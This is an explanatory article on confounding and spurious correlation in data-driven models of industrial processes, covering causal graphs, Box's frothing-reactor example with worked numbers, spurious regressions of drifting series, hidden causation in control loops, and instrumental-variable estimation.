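# Spurious correlation and confounding in data-driven models of industrial processes

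## Prediction, intervention and changing conditions in a process plant

A data-driven model of an industrial process is a formula whose coefficients are fitted to a plant's recorded measurements rather than derived from physics or chemistry. Refineries, chemical works and drug manufacturers use such models to estimate product quality, detect faults and find better operating settings. The models rely on correlations, some of which exist because one variable acts on another, as when a hotter vessel speeds up a reaction. Other correlations are spurious, meaning that two variables move together although neither acts on the other, often because a third variable, called a confounder, drives both. A model that relies on a spurious correlation can predict well for years and then fail when somebody changes a setting or a supplier.

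### The plant and its record

In a continuous process, raw material flows in and product flows out without interruption, and operators try to keep the plant near one steady state. A batch process runs in cycles. Ziletti (2026), in *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, describes the usual cycle: operators fill a vessel, heat it, hold it while the reaction runs, cool it and empty it, then repeat the same recipe hundreds of times.

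Both kinds of plant have sensors that measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and actuators, such as valves and pumps, that change them. A setpoint is a variable's target value. A controller compares the sensor reading with the setpoint and adjusts an actuator to reduce the difference, for example by opening a coolant valve when the vessel is too hot.

The readings go into a database, which for a batch plant holds minute-by-minute curves for tens of variables and a batch record of the amounts charged, the raw-material lots, and the setpoints and duration of each phase. These data come from routine operation, in which nobody varied the inputs to learn their effects. Rotari and Kulahci (2025) note in *Correlation to causality* that companies usually collect them for documentation, such as tracing a bad batch in a recall. Operating conditions and instruments also change over the years, so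 often only the most recent data are fit for analysis.

Plant operators often lack fast measurements of the quantities they most need to know. Purity or yield, for example, may require a laboratory analysis whose result arrives too late for operators to use. A soft sensor is a model that estimates such a quantity from variables that are easy to measure. Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, write it as y = f(d, X), where X stands for the easy measurements, d for unknown noise and y for the quality variable. They credit an early version of the idea to Weber and Brosilow in 1972 and date the name to the mid-1980s. Refiners now use soft sensors to estimate the composition of crude oil, and drug makers use them to monitor quality during production. Other soft sensors detect faults or check the readings of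 physical instruments.

### Why plant variables move together

A plant may log hundreds of variables, but their variation comes from far fewer sources. MacGregor and Cinar, in *Monitoring, Fault Diagnosis, Fault-Tolerant Control and Optimization*, list the main sources as raw materials, the environment, and operators who change several settings together. A new lot of raw material can shift the temperature, pressure and gas flow at once. The operating schedule also creates correlations. Every batch has a heat-up phase, so the variables that rise during heat-up are correlated, whether or not they affect one another.

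Recycle streams also create correlations. Many plants send unreacted material from the separation stage back to the reactor, so a downstream upset can return upstream. Thornhill, Bauer and Meaburn (2005), in *Cause and effect analysis of chemical processes*, traced a disturbance that had spread across an industrial plant to a recycle, and confirmed the diagnosis with further tests on the plant.

Control loops make process variables depend on each other by design. When a loop works, the actuator moves with whatever disturbs the process. When it works badly, the dependence can be even stronger. Landman and colleagues (2019) mention, for example, valve friction, which sets off a steady oscillation that a controller cannot remove. People also create feedback when they correct a process. *Identification of Critical Process Parameters from Observational Data, a Causal Inference Perspective* lists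 corrective interventions, along with recipes and control loops, among the reasons for such dependence. An operator who raises the stirring speed whenever a batch looks poor will leave a record in which fast stirring goes with poor batches.

If two inputs always moved together in the plant's records, no fitting method can separate their effects. MacGregor and Cinar state that without independent variation in a manipulated variable, the data contain no information about what that variable does alone. Mature plants also run very steadily, and Rotari and Kulahci found that such processes generate data with hardly any variation to study.

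### A small plant as a causal graph

In a hypothetical batch reactor that makes a solid product, the target, Y, is the yield. For each batch, the plant logs the temperature of the feed (F), the temperature of the vessel during the hold (T), the flow of gas out of the vent (G) and the moisture of the product after drying (M). It does not log U, the amount of impurity in the raw-material lot. The impurity also reacts, giving off heat and gas. The heat warms the vessel, and a warmer vessel raises the yield. The gas leaves through the vent and has no effect on the yield. A higher yield puts more solid through the same dryer, so the product comes out wetter.

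A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it acts on directly. For this plant the arrows are:

- F → T and U → T
- U → G
- T → Y
- Y → M

Behind the graph stand structural equations, one for each variable:

- T := f₁(F, U, N₁)
- G := f₂(U, N₂)
- Y := f₃(T, N₃)
- M := f₄(Y, N₄)

F and U have no causes inside the model. Each N is a noise term that represents everything the graph omits. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) gives the general form, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. An ordinary equation between yield and moisture could also be solved for yield, but adding moisture to the product does not increase the yield.

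An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the equations it replaces one assignment and leaves the others alone, and in the graph it deletes the arrows that point into the variable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes as "breaking" them. An engineer who throttles the vent so that the gas flow is always g replaces the second equation with G := g. (This is an idealisation. If throttling the vent also raised the pressure in the vessel, and pressure affected the reaction, the engineer would have intervened on two things.)

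Ziletti sorts the variables a plant records into four roles for a given target. In the small plant, vessel temperature, feed temperature, vent gas and moisture all correlate with the yield, but each has a different role. Vessel temperature is a direct cause of the yield. Feed temperature is an ancestor, because it acts on the yield only through the vessel temperature. Vent gas is a sibling, because it does not influence the yield but shares a cause, the impurity, with one of the yield's direct causes. Moisture is a descendant, because the yield acts on it.

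A variable's causal role depends on which other variables the plant records. If the plant removes the vessel thermometer, the process in the vessel stays the same, but feed temperature now counts as a direct cause of yield because no recorded variable lies between them.

### Observing a value and setting it

P(Y | G = g) is the distribution of yields among batches in which the vent gas happened to flow at rate g. P(Y | do(G = g)), in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, is the distribution that yields would have if an engineer set the flow to g in every batch. The two distributions can be very different.

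In the small plant, a high gas flow indicates an impure lot, and therefore a warm vessel and a good yield, so P(Y | G = g) shifts upwards as g rises. Setting the flow cuts the arrow from U to G, so the flow no longer carries information about the lot. Since no arrow leads from G to any other variable, P(Y | do(G = g)) = P(Y) for every g, and throttling the vent does not change the yield.

For vessel temperature, observing and setting happen to agree, because the impurity reaches the yield only through the temperature. Suppose now that the impurity also damages the catalyst, which adds an arrow from U to Y. Then

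- P(Y | T = t) = Σᵤ P(Y | T = t, U = u) P(U = u | T = t)
- P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σᵤ P(Y | T = t, U = u) P(U = u)

The two lines differ only in how they weight the lots. In the record, hot batches come disproportionately from impure lots, so comparing hot with cool batches partly compares impure with purer raw material. When the engineer sets the temperature, hot batches get the same mix of lots as any others. Temperature is still a direct cause here, but a regression on the record gives the wrong size for its effect, and possibly the wrong sign. The statistician George Box built a well-known reactor example on this pattern. The engineer could compute the second sum from routine data if the plant had logged U, but otherwise needs an experiment or a further assumption.

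*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that statistical models can answer causal questions, contrary to what some authors claim, unless "statistical" means a model of the observed setting alone. That seems right. A probabilistic model can describe a throttled vent, but it needs an assumption about which equations stay the same after the throttling, and the record of an unthrottled vent cannot supply that assumption.

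### Three uses of a model

Prediction while the plant runs as before is the least demanding use, because any stable correlation will do. Rotari and Kulahci give the example of a farmer whose cows come home before sunset if the next day will be fine and after sunset if it will rain. The farmer can use the cows to decide whether to put up a tent for a wedding. MacGregor and Cinar go further and argue that for passive uses, including monitoring and soft sensors, one wants a non-causal model that captures how all the variables move together in normal operation.

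A correlation that is good enough for prediction may not be enough for choosing which setting to change, because changing a variable that is correlated with an outcome may not change the outcome. MacGregor and Cinar call control and optimisation "active" uses of a model, and argue that they need causal models.

Prediction after conditions have shifted falls between these cases, because nobody is trying to change the target but the data no longer come from the distribution used to build the model. *Causal Mechanism Estimation in Multi-Sensor Systems Across Multiple Domains* (2025) reports that sensor data in manufacturing shift with the time of day, the machine, the type of part and the type of sensor. Cao and colleagues warn that soft sensors built on correlation alone may become unstable because of new raw materials, changed process dynamics and ageing instruments. They disagree with MacGregor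 and Cinar less than it first appears, because whether correlation is enough for a soft sensor, even though it is a passive device, depends on how long the plant stays the same.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) compares model types in a table with a single column for shifts and interventions, where statistical models get a "no" and causal models a "yes". This is fair as a statement about guarantees, but a plant engineer needs a finer distinction. Suppose the small plant, in its original form without the catalyst damage, switches to a new supplier whose impurity gives off twice as much gas for the same heat.

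| Variable | Role for the yield | Predicts yield while the plant runs as before | Old formula still holds after the change of supplier | Changing it changes the yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel temperature | direct cause | yes | yes | yes |
| Feed temperature | ancestor | yes | yes | yes, through the vessel |
| Vent gas | sibling | yes | no, it overestimates the yield | no |
| Moisture | descendant | yes, once the batch is dry | yes | no |

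Moisture still predicts yield after this shift, although adjusting it would not change yield. It would stop predicting yield after a different change, such as a new dryer setting. A predictor keeps working after a shift if the equations that link it to the target stay the same, and which equations stay the same depends on what changed in the plant. The argument for using direct causes as inputs is that fewer equations link them to the target. In this plant, only the equation for Y links vessel temperature to yield, and changes in the feed, the lots, the vent or the dryer do not alter it. An ageing catalyst does alter it, and the temperature model then fails along with the others.

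### Conditional independence

An engineer with only the record has one main tool for telling the roles apart. A and B are independent conditional on C if, among cases with the same value of C, knowing B does not alter the probabilities for A:

P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, says in this case that C screens off B from A.

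Vent gas flow and yield rise and fall together across all batches, but the correlation disappears among batches in which the vessel stood at 80 °C. Gas flow still varies within this group because the lots differ in impurity, but with temperature fixed, yield varies only with noise unrelated to the gas. Conditioning on vessel temperature, the direct cause of yield, removes the false association. A regression can do this in one step. If its inputs include vessel temperature, with the right shape of curve for its effect, the coefficient on vent gas goes to zero.

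Feed temperature drops out in the same way, even though it is a real cause of yield, because it affects yield only through the vessel. This is an example of the Markov condition, which holds that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not influence. Moisture never drops out because it is an effect of yield, and only its later place in the process identifies it as one. The screening also needs good temperature measurements. If the recorded temperature is noisy or rounded into "high" and "low", holding it constant keeps the true temperature only roughly constant, and some of the false association with vent gas remains.

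Conditioning on vessel temperature by selecting the batches at 80 °C removes one false association but creates another, between feed temperature and vent gas flow. Over all batches the two are unrelated, since feed temperature depends on, for example, the weather, and gas flow depends on the supplier. But if the feed was cold and the vessel still reached 80 °C, the heat probably came from another source, quite possibly an impure lot, which would also raise the gas flow. Within this group, cold feed therefore goes with high gas flow. This happens because vessel temperature is a common effect of the feed and the impurity, and fixing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other.

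Engineers can easily condition on a common effect by accident when they clean the data, for example by dropping all batches outside the temperature tolerance. Keeping only the batches with a good yield has a similar result, because yield depends on vessel temperature and selecting on yield therefore partly selects on vessel temperature. Adding an input to a regression can also cause the problem. If the impurity damages the catalyst as well, a regression of yield on both feed and vessel temperature will give the feed a coefficient that does not measure any effect of the feed, because at a fixed vessel temperature a colder feed indicates a lot with more of the impurity.

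### What causal discovery assumes

Causal discovery reverses this reasoning and infers the arrows from the dependences in the data. Even unlimited data may not identify a unique causal structure. For example, feed temperature (F) and yield (Y) are dependent, but become independent given vessel temperature (T). The chain F → T → Y implies this pattern, but so do the reversed chain Y → T → F and the fork F ← T → Y. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that observational data fit a class of causal structures, however elaborate the learning method. Knowledge of the process can narrow this class. Here, the feed enters before the vessel warms and the yield comes last, so only the first chain remains.

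To get this far, methods usually assume that there are no hidden common causes, meaning that any variable that acts on two recorded variables is itself recorded. The small plant breaks this assumption if U is left out. In the logged data, feed temperature and vent gas are then independent, each is related to vessel temperature, and they become dependent once vessel temperature is fixed. The only graph without hidden causes that fits this pattern is F → T ← G. An engineer who trusts the assumption will wrongly conclude, even with perfect data and correct reasoning, that vent gas heats the vessel and so raises the yield. If hidden causes are allowed, the true structure is again a candidate, but so are several others. Cao and colleagues call the assumption that all confounders are observable "often impractical", which seems right for a plant where nobody measures every property of every lot.

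Another common assumption is that the graph has no cycles, meaning that no variable affects itself through a chain of others. Control loops and recycle streams appear to violate this. For example, the vessel temperature moves the coolant valve, and the valve changes the vessel temperature. Ziletti avoids the cycle by giving each variable a separate node for every time step. The temperature at one step then moves the valve at the next, which changes the temperature at the step after that, so the loop becomes a chain. This works if the plant samples faster than the loop responds. In hourly or per-batch averages, the whole chain falls inside one row of the table, so the graph has a cycle again.

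The last of the usual assumptions, faithfulness, requires that variables joined by a causal path are also statistically dependent. An independence in the data then reflects a missing connection rather than two influences that cancel exactly. For linear equations, the combinations of coefficients that produce exact cancellation have measure zero, meaning they make up a vanishingly small share of all possible combinations. *Graphical Causal Models* says that such cancellation would take an "elaborate conspiracy", which almost any small change in the system would destroy. This argument is persuasive where nobody chose the coefficients, but engineers in a plant tune a control loop so that the valve offsets the disturbance. The better they tune it, the less trace the disturbance leaves in the temperature record.

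## Box's reactor: pressure, frothing and an unmeasured impurity

George Box published the best-known example of confounding in a chemical plant in 1966, in a short paper, "Use and Abuse of Regression". He had given a talk with that title in November 1964, in a panel on regression at the Army Research Office's *Conference on the Design of Experiments in Army Research, Development, and Testing*. In the example, an engineer wants to raise the yield of a reactor and has only routine records. The raw material contains varying amounts of an unmeasured impurity, which lowers the yield and makes the reactor's contents froth. When operators see froth, they raise the pressure, as the plant's standard procedure requires, and the froth subsides. The pressure has no effect on the yield.

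In the records, high pressure therefore goes with low yield. An engineer who regresses yield on pressure gets a negative coefficient, very likely a "highly significant" one, and may decide to run the plant at lower pressure. This will not change the yield, but it will cause the frothing to return.

The causal graph has one arrow from impurity to yield and another from impurity to froth. A third arrow, from froth to pressure, exists only because the operators follow the procedure. (Pressure also affects the froth a little later.) No arrow leads from pressure to yield. The vent gas in the small plant above was correlated with yield for much the same reason, but there chemistry determined how much gas the impurity gave off. Here the link between impurity and pressure depends on an operating rule, which a plant manager can easily change. An automatic controller that raised the pressure in response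 to froth would create the same kind of link.

Somebody who only watches the plant can still use the regression to forecast a poor yield from the pressure gauge, and will usually be right, but the regression will mislead them about what changing the pressure would do. Box argued that the only way to learn this is to interfere with the system. Thirty years later, in *Quality Quandaries*, Box (1996) made the same distinction for routine operating records, which he called happenstance data. A regression on such data may be useful for predicting future values of a series and still be "totally misleading" about causes.

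Researchers outside industry still have trouble distinguishing the two uses. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) examined 57 papers from the June 2022 issues of three medical journals and classified the purpose of the 36 that used regression as descriptive, predictive, causal or "vague".

### The example in numbers

The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not Box's. Let u be the amount of impurity, x the pressure and y the yield, each measured as a deviation from its average:

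- x = 2u + e
- y = −3u + n

The term e is variation in pressure that has nothing to do with the impurity, for instance because some operators react to froth sooner than others. The term n is everything else that affects the yield. The three quantities u, e and n are independent of one another, and each has variance 1. Pressure does not appear in the equation for yield, so its true effect is zero. From the two equations,

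- Var(x) = 4 + 1 = 5
- Var(y) = 9 + 1 = 10
- Cov(x, y) = 2 × (−3) = −6

A regression of yield on pressure has the slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = −6/5 = −1.2, and the correlation is −6/√50, or about −0.85. Predicting the average yield for every batch gives an error variance of 10, and predicting −1.2x reduces it to 10 − 36/5 = 2.8. Pressure thus "explains" 72% of the variance in yield, which most engineers would consider good for a one-variable model.

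The false slope follows from a general formula. If the yield is y = bx + cu + n, where b is the true effect of pressure and c that of the impurity, then a regression that leaves out u has the slope

b + c × Cov(x, u)/Var(x)

The second term is the confounding bias, which is zero only if the impurity does not affect the yield or the pressure does not vary with the impurity. In the example, b is 0 and the bias is −3 × 2/5 = −1.2, so the whole slope is bias. If higher pressure instead raised the yield by 0.5 per unit, the regression slope would be −0.7, and an engineer who relied on it to increase the yield would lower the pressure when they should raise it.

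Now suppose the engineer sets the pressure without regard to froth, with variance 1. The old model still predicts −1.2x, but x is now unrelated to y, so the error variance is 10 + 1.2² × 1 = 11.44. This is worse than the variance of 10 from ignoring the gauge and guessing the average, because the changes in the model's predictions with pressure now only add noise.

### Which changes break the model

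While operators follow the old rule, the model's error in any batch is

y − (−1.2x) = −0.6u + 1.2e + n

The model accounts for most of the impurity's effect because the pressure rises with the impurity. For every unit of u, the prediction falls by 2.4, compared with a true fall of 3. The model therefore still works when the raw material is dirtier, but not when people change how they set the pressure. The table gives the mean squared error (the error variance plus the square of any systematic error) after several changes to the plant.

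| Change in the plant | Model fitted to the old record | Guessing the old average yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 10 |
| Average impurity rises by 1, same rule | 3.16 | 19 |
| Variance of impurity rises from 1 to 4, same rule | 3.88 | 37 |
| Operators respond half as strongly to the impurity | 5.68 | 10 |
| Pressure set without regard to froth, variance 1 | 11.44 | 10 |
| Pressure lowered by 3 in every batch, operators still respond to froth | 15.76 | 10 |

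With more impurity, the model somewhat underestimates the yield losses, because its slope of −1.2 was best for the old mix of impurity-driven and accidental pressure changes. But its advantage over guessing grows, because yield varies more and the pressure gauge still tracks most of that variation.

A new operating rule increases the model's error more. The error doubles if operators respond half as strongly, perhaps because the plant has started adding an antifoam agent. Because the chemistry and raw material have not changed, an engineer would not find the cause by examining the reactor.

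The last row shows the change that somebody would make based on the regression. According to the fitted slope, lowering the pressure by 3 units should raise the yield by 3.6, but the yield does not change. An engineer who then refits the model to the new batches will again get a slope of exactly −1.2, with a different intercept, because operators still raise the pressure when they see froth. Only comparing the average yield before and after the change would reveal the mistake, and that comparison is easy to get wrong in a plant where other things also change.

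### Why more data and better algorithms do not help

With 100 batches, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −1.35 to −1.05. With 10,000 batches, it narrows to between −1.215 and −1.185. The true effect, zero, lies far outside both intervals. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by how the plant was run, because every batch followed the same operating rule.

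A more flexible model, such as a neural network, would have the same problem. If u, e and n follow normal distributions, the average yield at pressure x is exactly −1.2x, so with enough data the network would learn the same straight line. Testing it on held-out batches would not reveal the problem, because those batches come from the same record. The error variance in that test would be about 2.8.

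A second imaginary plant makes the difficulty plain. It has no impurity, its pressure varies with variance 5 for reasons unrelated to anything else, and pressure really does lower the yield:

y = −1.2x + n′

where n′ has variance 2.8. The variance of the yield is 1.44 × 5 + 2.8 = 10, and its covariance with pressure is −6. With normal distributions throughout, the two plants produce pressure and yield records with identical statistical properties. Yet lowering the pressure by one unit gains 1.2 units of yield in the second plant and nothing in the first. Any algorithm that receives only these two columns must give the same answer for both plants, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. What distinguishes them is the knowledge that operators react to froth, and a shift operator could supply that in one sentence.

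### When measuring the impurity helps

If the plant starts measuring the impurity in its raw material, the engineer can regress yield on both pressure and impurity. With enough batches, the coefficient on pressure approaches 0, which is the true effect of pressure on yield. The coefficient on impurity approaches −3, and the error variance falls to 1. This model keeps working when the operating rule changes because the equation for yield doesn't depend on the rule.

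Two things can spoil this. The first is that operators may follow the operating rule too closely. Separating the effect of pressure from that of impurity requires batches with the same impurity and different pressures, and only e provides them. The standard error of the pressure coefficient is roughly 1/√(N × Var(e)) for N batches. With 100 batches and Var(e) = 1, that is 0.1, which is good enough. If careful operators reduce Var(e) to 0.01, the standard error rises to 1, almost as large as the false slope the engineer was trying to remove.

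Measurement error is the other difficulty. If the laboratory's result equals the true impurity plus an independent error of variance q, the coefficient on pressure settles at

−6/(5 + 1/q)

instead of at zero. An analysis with q = 0.1, whose error variance is only a tenth of the variance in the impurity itself, leaves a coefficient of −0.4. A third of the original bias remains after what most laboratories would probably consider a decent measurement.

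Recording the froth may be cheaper than measuring the impurity, and it would work as well, because in Box's example the impurity influences the pressure only through the froth that operators see. Among batches with equal froth, any remaining differences in pressure are unrelated to the impurity, so comparing their yields gives the true effect of pressure. The operator has to record the froth before adjusting the pressure, because the froth that remains afterwards is a common effect of impurity and pressure, and selecting on it would bring back a false association.

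If the plant has recorded neither impurity nor froth, the remaining option is to vary the pressure on purpose, as Box favoured. The plant can do this in a designed experiment or through small planned changes during normal production, a method Box called evolutionary operation.

### Drifting series that have nothing to do with each other

In the reactor, a real common cause connects pressure and yield, but Box also warned in his 1996 article of a problem that can arise without one. Regression on happenstance data, he wrote, can be "disastrously affected" when the residual errors are not independent of each other. Successive errors in plant data are often alike because the conditions behind them change slowly as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and instruments lose their calibration. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *hey here are some amazing articles by george box from around 1990*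 (2023), Box wrote that "if left to itself any process will drift away from its initial state", and that keeping one steady takes a great deal of effort.

The classic account of what drift does to a regression is *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (Granger and Newbold, 1974). Granger and Newbold had noticed that respected economists kept publishing equations with a nearly perfect fit and strongly autocorrelated errors, meaning errors that resembled the ones just before them. They suspected that many of the relationships in these equations did not exist. Newbold had written with Box in 1971 about how easily such a model can arise.

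The mechanism is simplest to see in a series where each value is φ times the previous one plus a fresh random shock. When φ is 0 the values are independent, and when φ is close to 1 the series wanders slowly, staying above its average for a long stretch and then below it. A short record of such a series may contain only one or two large swings. If a second, unrelated series also has one or two swings, they will either roughly coincide with those of the first or roughly oppose them, and in both cases the correlation is strong. For two unrelated series with coefficients φ and φ*, each of length T, Granger and Newbold give the variance of the sample correlation R as approximately

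Var(R) = (1/T) × (1 + φφ*)/(1 − φφ*)

With 20 independent readings, the variance of the correlation is 0.05, so the correlation will usually be small. With 20 readings and φ = φ* = 0.9, the variance is about 0.47, which is also the expected value of R², the share of variance that one series appears to explain in the other. By this formula, the 20 drifting readings carry about as much information about the correlation as two independent ones. Once φ exceeds 0.86 with 20 readings, zero is no longer the single most likely value of the correlation.

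Reading the instruments more often helps little, because closely spaced readings of a slow process are nearly identical. A plant that logs a temperature every minute collects over half a million values a year, but if the temperature drifts over weeks, those values record only a few dozen separate swings. Standard significance tests assume that every row is independent evidence.

Granger and Newbold then simulated the extreme case, φ = 1, in which each value is the previous one plus a random shock. Such a series, called a random walk, has no fixed average to return to. They generated two unrelated random walks of 50 values, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. At the 5% level, about 5 of the 100 regressions should have shown a significant relationship, but roughly three-quarters did. In the usual test, a coefficient is significant if it is more than about twice its standard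 error. Here the ratio averaged 4.5 instead of the normal 0.8, and Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold would have to be 11.2.

A further experiment used up to five unrelated inputs and added a second kind of series, a random walk plus independent noise, which reasonably describes a drifting plant variable read by a noisy instrument. The simulations also repeated each regression using the changes between consecutive readings.

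| Series | Number of unrelated inputs | False relationships found, original values | Average R², original values | False relationships found, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| Random walks | 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |
| Random walks plus noise | 1 | 64% | 0.20 | 8% |
| Random walks plus noise | 5 | 90% | 0.45 | 13% |

An engineer who searches a plant's database for variables related to a drifting yield faces much the same problem as the simulated economist. If 200 logged variables drifted like these random walks but were unrelated to the yield, around 150 of them would pass the test. Real plant variables mostly drift less freely because controllers and operators pull them back, so the number should be lower. It could still be far above the ten expected from a 5% test.

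### What differencing cures

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous reading. Box and Gwilym Jenkins had recommended it in their 1970 book on time series. The changes in a random walk are its shocks, which are independent. In the simulations, the rate of false findings after differencing fell to between 2% and 10%, close to the intended 5%.

The residuals show when such treatment may be necessary. The Durbin–Watson statistic d is the sum of squared differences between successive residuals divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is near 2 when the residuals are independent and near 0 when each closely resembles the last. In the simulations with one random walk as input, d averaged 0.32. Granger and Newbold concluded that a low d means the equation is wrongly specified, however high its R². They cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock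 and one other variable for 1947 to 1962, which had an R² of 0.99 and a d of 0.59. When the regression was run on yearly changes instead, R² (corrected for the number of inputs) was −0.03. The near-perfect fit came entirely from the slow movement of all the series over those years.

Even in the simulations, differencing random walks with added noise produced false findings about twice as often as it should have, because the noise in one reading enters two successive changes with opposite signs and so makes them dependent. Granger and Newbold therefore did not offer differencing as a universal cure. They suggested fitting the model to both the original values and the changes, and comparing the results. They were also working on a more thorough method of predicting each series from its own past and then looking for relationships among the prediction errors.

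Differencing also does nothing about confounding. In the reactor example with independent batches, differencing successive batches doubles both the variance of the pressure and its covariance with the yield, so the slope is −12/10, again −1.2. The residuals from the regression on the original data could show no autocorrelation, with d close to 2, because nothing in that plant drifts. An engineer who has dealt with autocorrelation has ruled out one way for unrelated variables to look related, but still has to ask why the operators changed the pressure.

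## A control loop that hides the cause it acts on

In Box's reactor, operators who reacted to froth created a correlation between two variables that had no effect on each other. Feedback can also remove the correlation between a cause and its effect. This happens when a controller adjusts an input in response to the variable that the input changes, as nearly every temperature, level and pressure loop in a plant does.

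### Kennaway's simulation

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller of this kind, with two equations:

- dO/dt = k(R − P)
- P = O + D

P is the controlled variable, for example the temperature of a vessel, and R is its setpoint. O is the controller's output, here the heat it supplies, and D is the disturbance, which is everything else that warms or cools the vessel. The controller integrates the difference between P and R, so O keeps changing until the two are equal.

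Kennaway held R at 0 and gave the controller a gain k of 100, so that it settled about 0.01 seconds after a sudden change. The disturbance varied smoothly and at random with a standard deviation of 1, and took about a second to lose all memory of its earlier value. It was therefore much slower than the loop. The run lasted 1,000 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds. (A real vessel would need minutes or hours instead, but only the ratio of the two speeds matters.)

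The heat and the temperature had a correlation of 0.002, although each acts directly on the other. The disturbance also acts directly on the temperature, but their correlation was 0.043. Kennaway estimated that in a run of this length any correlation below about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The heat and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although the controller cannot sense the disturbance, which affects the heat only through the temperature.

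### Where the correlation went

With R at 0, the first equation becomes P = −(1/k) × dO/dt, so the temperature depends only on how fast the heat is changing, not on how much heat there is. Over a long run, a smooth quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through each level on the way up about as often as on the way down. Kennaway's proof uses the fact that the integral of x × dx/dt is x²/2, which depends only on the values of x at the start and end of the run and does not grow with the run's length.

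The other two correlations follow by arithmetic. Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, the covariance of P with D is just the variance of P, and that of O with D is minus the variance of O. Writing σ for a standard deviation,

- corr(P, D) = σ(P)/σ(D)
- corr(O, D) = −σ(O)/σ(D)

In Kennaway's run, the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the temperature. One divided by 23.2 is 0.043, and √(1 − 0.043²) is 0.999, which are the magnitudes of the two values in the simulation. A better controller would bring the first value closer to 0 and the second closer to −1, because the heat must offset any disturbance to keep the temperature steady.

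The usual defence of faithfulness is that causal influences cancel exactly only by coincidence. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for time-series causal discovery methods, creates violations of faithfulness by having one variable act on another by two routes and adjusting the coefficients until the routes cancel. Kennaway's loop needs no such adjustment, because the correlation between heat and temperature is zero for every value of k, and the correlation between disturbance and temperature is close to zero for every large k.

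Kennaway added a transport delay to the plant, short enough for the loop to remain stable, and it made little difference. When the disturbance was ten times faster than the loop, the controller could no longer oppose it, so the other correlations changed completely. The output still had no correlation with the controlled variable.

### When the setpoint also varies

In a second simulation the setpoint varied in the same manner as the disturbance and independently of it. The error is R − P.

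| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation, setpoint fixed | Correlation, setpoint varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | yes | 0.002 | 0.718 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | yes | 0.043 | −0.031 |
| Error and output | yes | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Output and disturbance | no | −0.999 | −0.718 |
| Setpoint and controlled variable | no | setpoint constant | 0.998 |

The temperature now follows the setpoint almost perfectly, and the heat is close to R − D, the amount needed to reach the setpoint despite the disturbance. R and D each contribute half of the heat's variance, so the heat's correlation is about 0.71 (1/√2) with R and −0.71 with D. The heat and the temperature are now correlated, as a naive reader of the causal graph would expect. But the error, the only thing this controller responds to, still has no correlation with the heat.

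The correlation of 0.718 is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. One unit of heat raises the temperature by one unit, but regressing temperature on heat in this simulation would give a slope of only about 0.5.

### What a regression estimates

A version without dynamics shows what the regression is picking up. Let y be the controlled variable, u the input that the controller adjusts and v the disturbance, with the setpoint fixed at zero:

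- y = Gu + v
- u = −Ky

The engineer wants to know G, the effect of the input. But the second equation holds throughout the record, so every row satisfies y = −u/K, whatever G is. Suppose G = 0.5 and K = 2. Solving the two equations gives y = v/2 and u = −v, so the fitted slope is −0.5, with an R² of 1. Raising the input by one unit would raise y by 0.5, but the regression predicts a fall of 0.5. Under this controller, the fitted line would be the same if the input had no effect or ten times the effect.

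The regression has measured the controller. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) surveyed the then fast-growing literature on this problem and credited Box and MacGregor, among others, with pointing out that correlation-based methods return the inverse of the feedback instead of the plant.

### The setpoint as an instrument

Now let someone vary the setpoint r for reasons unrelated to the disturbance, so that u = K(r − y). Then

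- y = (GKr + v)/(1 + GK)
- u = K(r − v)/(1 + GK)

Ordinary regression improves only slowly as the setpoint varies more. If w is the setpoint's share of the combined variance of r and v, the slope is wG − (1 − w)/K, a weighted average of the plant's G and the inverted controller's −1/K. In the example, the slope is w − 0.5. It is 0 when the setpoint and disturbance vary equally, and it reaches 0.4 only when the setpoint's variance is nine times the disturbance's.

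Comparing both signals with the setpoint works much better:

- cov(r, y) = GK × Var(r)/(1 + GK)
- cov(r, u) = K × Var(r)/(1 + GK)

The first covariance divided by the second is exactly G. With Var(r) = 1, the example gives 0.5/1 = 0.5. The disturbance does not affect the ratio because it is uncorrelated with the setpoint. The controller's gain cancels because it multiplies both covariances, so the engineer does not need to know it.

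Statisticians call r an instrumental variable. The method uses only the part of the input's variation that came from a source unrelated to the disturbance. It requires that the setpoint move the input, be independent of the disturbance, and affect y only through u. Each of these conditions can fail in a plant. The setpoint and disturbance are correlated if a supervisor raises the setpoint whenever the raw material looks poor, or if a second controller calculates the setpoint from measurements of the product. If operators always change the stirring speed along with the temperature setpoint, the ratio wrongly includes the effect of stirring in the estimated effect of heat. The record alone cannot rule out these failures, because nobody has measured v.

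A setpoint that hardly moves is a weak instrument. With N independent readings, the standard error of the ratio in this example is about σ(v)/(σ(r)√N). If the setpoint and disturbance vary equally, 100 readings give a standard error of 0.1, but 10,000 readings are needed for the same precision if the setpoint varies a tenth as much as the disturbance.

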